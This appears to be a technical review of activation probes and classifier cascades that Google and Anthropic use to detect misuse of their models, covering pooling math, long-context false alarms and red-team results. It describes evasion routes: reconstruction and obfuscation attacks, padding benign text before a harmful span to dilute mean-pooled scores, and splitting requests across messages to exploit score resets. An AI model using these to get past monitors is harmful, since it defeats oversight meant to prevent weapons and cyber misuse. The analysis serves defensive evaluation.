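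Calculating AUROC separately for each length band solves both problems but doesn't test the threshold. A probe can rank inputs perfectly within every band and still flag all the long benign ones if their scores are above a threshold chosen on short inputs. The developer also needs each band's FPR and FNR at the threshold the system will use. A high AUROC with poor error rates suggests a badly chosen threshold, while a low AUROC in the long band suggests dilution, stray high scores or representation shift. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues consider the detection rate at any single FPR too noisy, which is one reason they measured the area under the ROC curve over a range of low FPRs.

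Averages over several classifiers or test sets have the same weakness. *LongGuard* tested fifteen classifiers, and the share of safe inputs they correctly passed changed by only 1.3 points on average between the shortest and longest inputs, but the change for individual classifiers ranged from a fall of 32 points to a rise of 17. The largest falls came from classifiers that often failed to produce a readable verdict on long inputs, which *LongGuard* counted as false alarms.

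A weighted error can also hide a long-context failure, as the Gemini results showed. With the weights Kramár and colleagues state, missing every long attack adds only 3.9 percentage points to the weighted error. For ranking designs by a single number, the worst error rate in any length band, measured against a limit set in advance, is safer than the average. It is also noisier because it depends on one band, so the longest band needs enough inputs for a reliable estimate.

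## Running pooled probes in production at Google and Anthropic

A deployed probe scores text while the model is still reading or writing it, so it must update its pooled score after every token. Storing all the activations until the end isn't practical because they take up gigabytes of memory for a long input. Each of the main pooling rules can instead run on a few stored numbers.

### Updating the score after each token

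| Pooling rule | Numbers stored per head | Update when a token arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Highest score so far | Replace it if the new score is higher |
| Mean | Sum of the scores, number of tokens | Add the new score and count one more token |
| Window of w tokens | Last w scores, highest window average so far | Drop the oldest score, add the newest and compare the new average with the highest |
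| EMA | Current average | Mix in the new score at the fixed rate a |
| Attention | Current average, total weight | Mix in the new score at a rate that depends on its weight |

A ten-head MultiMax probe stores ten numbers. Google's rolling attention probe stores 21 numbers per head, because it keeps the token score and query score of each of the last ten tokens, plus the highest window score so far. An EMA needs only one number if the system acts as soon as the average crosses the threshold, and a second if the system also records the highest value reached.

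The update for attention pooling is less obvious, because each new token changes the softmax weights of all the earlier ones. Kramár and colleagues show that the probe can still avoid going back to them. Let Zₙ be the sum of e^(aⱼ) over the first n tokens, where aⱼ is a token's query score, and let Pₙ be the pooled score so far. The weighted sum of the token scores is then Zₙ·Pₙ. A new token with token score s and query score a adds e^a to the total weight and e^a·s to the weighted sum:

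Zₙ₊₁ = Zₙ + e^a

Pₙ₊₁ = (Zₙ·Pₙ + e^a·s) / Zₙ₊₁

If β = e^a / Zₙ₊₁ is the new token's share of the weight, the old tokens' share is 1 − β, and the second equation becomes

Pₙ₊₁ = Pₙ + β·(s − Pₙ)

The table follows three tokens, of which the second looks harmful:

| Token | Token score s | Query score a | Total weight Z | Share β | Pooled score P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
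| 2 | +4 | 2 | 8.39 | 0.881 | +3.28 |
| 3 | −2 | 0 | 9.39 | 0.107 | +2.72 |

Calculating the softmax over all three tokens at once gives the same answer, (−2 + 7.39·4 − 2)/9.39 = 2.72.

Z can grow too large for a computer's number format, so Kramár and colleagues store its logarithm, ℓ. For each new token with query score a, they update ℓ to m + ln(e^(ℓ−m) + e^(a−m)), where m is the larger of ℓ and a. This formula never raises e to a positive power. After a million tokens with query scores of 0, ℓ is only 13.8.

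The update has the same form as an EMA, except that the rate β shrinks as the total weight grows. In the worked example with d = 6, if the first harmful token follows 950 benign tokens, its β is 0.30 and it raises the pooled score by 1.8. If it follows 999,950 benign tokens, its β is 0.0004 and it raises the score by 0.002. An EMA with a rate of 0.5 rises by the same amount in both cases.

Checking the score continuously also changes which attacks an average can catch. Suppose a mean-pooled probe has a threshold of −1.85 and checks its score after every token from the 1,000th on. If the 50-token harmful span is among the first 1,000 tokens, the score at the first check is about −1.70, and the probe flags the input before later text can dilute the span. If the span comes at the end of a million tokens, the score never gets near the threshold, so an attacker would put the benign text first.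 Starting the checks much earlier would cause many false alarms, since the mean after one token is that token's score, and 44% of benign tokens score above −1.85.

Kramár and colleagues classify only the user's input, and they leave open whether their probes could flag a response partway through.

### One alarm can mark a whole session

A running maximum never falls, whether it tracks single-token scores, window averages or EMA values. Once it crosses a fixed threshold, it stays above that threshold until the system resets it. An EMA's current value can fall back below the threshold. With a rate of 0.5 and benign scores of −2, for example, it falls from +4 to −0.5 in two tokens.

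For a single response this matters little, because the system has already acted. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues note that in their streaming setup one flag blocks everything after it. In an hours-long coding session, a single false alarm could affect all the remaining work.

Suppose a session has 100 benign exchanges, each with an independent 5.5% chance of an alarm. If the score resets after every exchange, the system escalates 5.5% of them on average. If it never resets, the system escalates every exchange from the first alarm onward, or 83% of them on average. Exchanges in one session tend to share a subject, so their alarms would cluster and the real difference would be smaller.

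After the score resets, activations may only weakly reflect an earlier request, so an attacker could exploit resets by spreading a request over several messages. Neither Google's nor Anthropic's paper appears to specify when the score resets. A compromise would be to keep the highest score from the last few exchanges, along with its position, so that a second classifier can examine the passage once and clear it.

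### Anthropic's probe and classifier

Anthropic's earlier system had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output, and each examined its text in isolation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe two types of attack that can evade this system. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful question through a codebase, for example as the return values of several functions, and tells the model to assemble the question and answer it. In an obfuscation attack, the model answers in code words or riddles that look harmless when read without the question.

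Both kinds of attack make the model less capable. Two attacks that combined fragments with disguised output cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a graduate-level science test from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. This gap suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less.

Reconstruction attacks are hard to detect with any pooling rule applied only to the input, since no passage there needs to look harmful. The team therefore uses an "exchange classifier", which keeps checking the response in the context of the prompt. The prompt's fragments often become recognisable when the model starts putting them together. This evidence comes after all the input, so an average over the whole exchange would dilute it, while an EMA would not.

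The current system has two stages:

1. A linear probe reads the activations from every layer of the model and smooths its token scores with an EMA. It screens every exchange as the model writes.
2. If the smoothed score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier, which Anthropic made by fine-tuning Claude Haiku 4.5.
3. The final score of an escalated exchange combines the two raw scores: 0.55 · probe + 0.45 · classifier.

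With thresholds that refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the probe alone let through about 1.4% of the attacks in the team's archive, nearly matching the Haiku classifier. Probes that read fewer layers did worse. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, which is a good reason to give it a second stage.

Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than combining two separate classifiers. The probe's ranking of the attacks agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than the two separate classifiers' rankings agreed with each other, so the probe added more new information. The team chose the weights for the combinations on the test data, which somewhat inflates their measured performance, but equal weights performed nearly as well as the best weights.

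These tests cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, one fiftieth the length of a million-token prompt. Anthropic appears to have published no error rates for this probe on longer inputs and no results broken down by length. The nearest evidence is Google's test of a different EMA probe, which raised many false alarms on long prompts.

### Refusals and red-teaming

From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic tested the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, which scores real conversations without acting on the verdicts. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage confirmed about one escalation in 110.

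Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare four systems. Compute is relative to the earlier system, and a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions about CBRN weapons:

| System | Compute | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
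| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large classifier | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The probe-based system needs about a fortieth of the exchange classifier's compute. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic also presents the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% reported for the original classifiers in 2025. But the team's own later implementation of that design refused only 0.073%, and the two systems in the middle of the table refused fewer conversations than the probe-based one. The saving in compute is therefore much better established than any improvement in false alarms. The 0.05% also covers all flagged traffic, so it could include a few real attacks.

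The red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the probe-based system. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. No one found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that gets the model to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

The probe-based system had the lowest rate of the four, one success in 198,000 attempts, but a rate based on a single success is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 successes per thousand attempts, which includes the rates of the other three systems. If the probe-based system were no better than the separate input and output classifiers, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 15% of the time. Anthropic also changed the test for the last two systems in the table, replacing four of the eight questions, raising the top reward to $35,000 and giving participants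 sample questions with grading criteria.

Bounty hunters may not be the strongest attackers either. Experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two separate classifiers, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also found that bugs in the surrounding software can act as jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the whole system end to end. One such test for a streaming probe compares its running score with the score calculated afterwards from all the token scores.

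The headline figures for this work differ between sources. The preprint and the abstract in the ICLR 2026 proceedings give a 40-fold reduction in compute, a refusal rate of 0.05% and over 1,700 hours of red-teaming, all of which describe the probe-based system. The abstract on the ICLR conference page gives a 5.4-fold reduction, a refusal rate of 0.036% and over 560,000 queries. Those figures match the cascade of two separate classifiers, which uses no probe. That abstract describes probes as a further exploration and probably belongs to an earlier version of the paper.

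### Google's deployment and its experimental cascade

Kramár and colleagues write that their findings "directly informed" the probes Google has put into production to detect misuse of Gemini for cyberattacks. They thank a separate group, the Gemini Introspection workstream, for adding the probes to the live system.

Google doesn't name the pooling rule it uses in production. Its paper calls the rolling attention probe the "selected probe", but this means it was selected for further experiments in the paper, and saying that Gemini uses it would be a guess. Google also gives no threshold, flag rate or escalation rate for live traffic. Anthropic's disclosure is therefore much more informative than Google's about deployment, though much less informative about long inputs.

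Google's cascade is an experiment on the same test data as its probe comparison. It has two thresholds. The system treats a prompt as benign if the probe's score is below the lower one and as an attack if the score is above the upper one, and asks a prompted Gemini model about the cases in between. To find the best pair of thresholds for each level of cost, the team works inward from the extremes:

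1. Sort the prompts by probe score, and start by sending all of them to the language model.
2. Calculate how the error would change if the probe alone cleared the lowest-scoring prompts, for every possible number of them. Do the same for flagging the highest-scoring ones.
3. Extend whichever end saves language-model calls at the smallest increase in error, and repeat until the probe handles everything.

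The error can fall along the way, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong. Some points on the resulting curve require a random choice between two pairs of thresholds, but the point with the lowest error never does. This helps security because attackers could beat a random choice by resubmitting a prompt until they got the lenient pair.

The best cascade sent about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kramár and colleagues report that it had a lower error than Flash alone, at roughly 2% of the cost. That cost seems too low for the share of cases sent. If all prompts were equally long, sending 8% of them to Flash would cost about 8% as much as sending them all. An appendix gives the share as about 3%, which would still cost more than the reported 2%. The cascade could reach 2% if the prompts it sent to Flash were shorter than average, but the paper doesn't say whether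 they were.

The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the cascade's lower error is tentative. The method behind the error bars is also rough, because it approximates the cascade's error as an average of the probe's and Flash's, weighted by the share of cases each handles. With the published errors of 2.64% for the probe and 2.04% for Flash, that gives 2.59% for the cascade, which is worse than Flash alone. A cascade can beat both of its parts only because the cases it passes to Flash aren't a random sample, and the approximation doesn't account for this.

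It is also unclear how independent the thresholds were of the test data. Kramár and colleagues first say that they set the thresholds on validation data, but later say that the results come from trying a range of thresholds and plotting the test error. They consider this harmless because they varied only one parameter. Still, the threshold with the lowest test error will usually do a little worse on new data.

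Flash was a better second stage than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost, even though the estimate understated Pro's cost by leaving out its reasoning tokens. Past a certain point, sending more cases to the language model increased the error.

### False alarms and diluted attacks in a cascade

A false alarm in the first stage uses some extra compute, but the second stage can correct it. In the Gemini test, the ten-head MultiMax probe flagged nearly 8% of long benign prompts, and Flash flagged 0.7%. If their errors were independent, a system that blocked only prompts flagged by both would block fewer than one in a thousand long benign prompts. It would also miss about 6% of the long attacks, nearly all because Flash failed to flag them.

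If a long context dilutes an attack's score so much that the probe misses it, the attack never reaches the second-stage classifier. The attention probe missed 88% of long attacks, so even a perfect classifier behind it would catch at most 12% of them.

Lowering the first stage's threshold helps only if attacks still score noticeably higher than benign inputs. In the worked example at a million tokens, the harmful span raises the mean-pooled score by just 0.3 standard deviations, so a threshold that sends 90% of attacks to the next stage would also send 84% of benign inputs. Max pooling sends nearly every attack and only 1% of benign inputs. The first stage should therefore use a pooling rule that resists dilution, even if its false-alarm rate would be too high for a probe that blocks users by itself.

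In Google's cascade, the probe alone decides cases that score above the upper threshold. The highest benign scores rise with length, so a long benign prompt could cross that threshold and be flagged without a second check.

In Anthropic's system, the probe's score has more than half the weight in the final score. If the final threshold were 0, a probe score of +3 would put the final score above it unless the classifier scored below −3.7, which means a probability of harm under 2.5%. In the worked example, lengthening the context from 1,000 to 1,000,000 tokens raises the highest benign score by 1.62 on average. With max pooling, that would add 0.9 to the final score regardless of the classifier's score.

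The escalation rate also understates the compute used on false alarms for long inputs. If the probe escalates 5.5% of benign 1,000-token exchanges, and every 1,000 tokens carries the same independent chance of an alarm, it escalates 43% of benign exchanges with 10,000 tokens and 99.7% of those with 100,000. In a mix of 99 benign exchanges of 1,000 tokens and one of 100,000, the probe would escalate only about 6% of the exchanges, but the second classifier would have to process 53% of the tokens.

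Anthropic's compute figures are some evidence on whether this happens in practice. The cascade without a probe ran a classifier a third of the size on everything and the large one on about 10% of traffic, which together used 43% of the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything. The cascade with a probe runs the large classifier on only 5.5% of traffic, which would reduce compute by a factor of 7.9, and Anthropic reports a reduction of roughly eight times. If Anthropic measured that reduction, the escalated exchanges were about as long as the average one. But Anthropic may have calculated it from the escalation rate, in which case it isn't evidence about length.

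### Disclosures from later in 2026

Anthropic has since extended the two-stage design from CBRN weapons to cyberattacks. SC World's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* describes this extension in Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives more detail. A probe screens all traffic and escalates anything it classifies as related to cybersecurity. A trained language model then decides whether to block the conversation, again taking the probe's result into account.

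The probe's task seems to have broadened. A long programming session can easily touch on security at some point, so a rule that takes the highest score would escalate many harmless sessions. That would waste resources, but it's a safer mistake than missing an attack. A false alarm also has milder consequences than a refusal, because on most interfaces an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers flagged requests.

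Anthropic weighted the training data for these classifiers toward longer-running agentic tasks, in which the model works through many steps by itself, because such tasks make large-scale abuse possible. This is the closest thing to a long-context measure in its description of the safeguard. The description doesn't name a pooling rule or give the length of the training examples. Anthropic also tests the safeguards with an automated attacker that gets 400 calls to the model, learns when the system has blocked it, and can return to an earlier point to try something else. If padding a request helps, an attacker with this feedback could discover that.

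Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successors to the 5.1 models in November. Fable 5.2 also has cybersecurity and biology safeguards.

According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI also uses activation classifiers, which it added for cyber abuse with GPT-5.6. For the later Astra model, it improved how its safeguards handle context across conversations and gave its monitoring systems more context for users it considers high-risk. OpenAI doesn't name a pooling rule or say whether the activation classifiers themselves combine scores from several conversations. If they do, the pooled input could be longer than any single prompt. A score that resets with each conversation would miss harm spread over several.

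OpenAI also warns that Astra's safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. A rule based on maxima would be expected to interrupt such tasks. But the warning also covers a separate monitor for unauthorized actions by the model, and OpenAI does not give false positive rates by length, so the cause is unclear.
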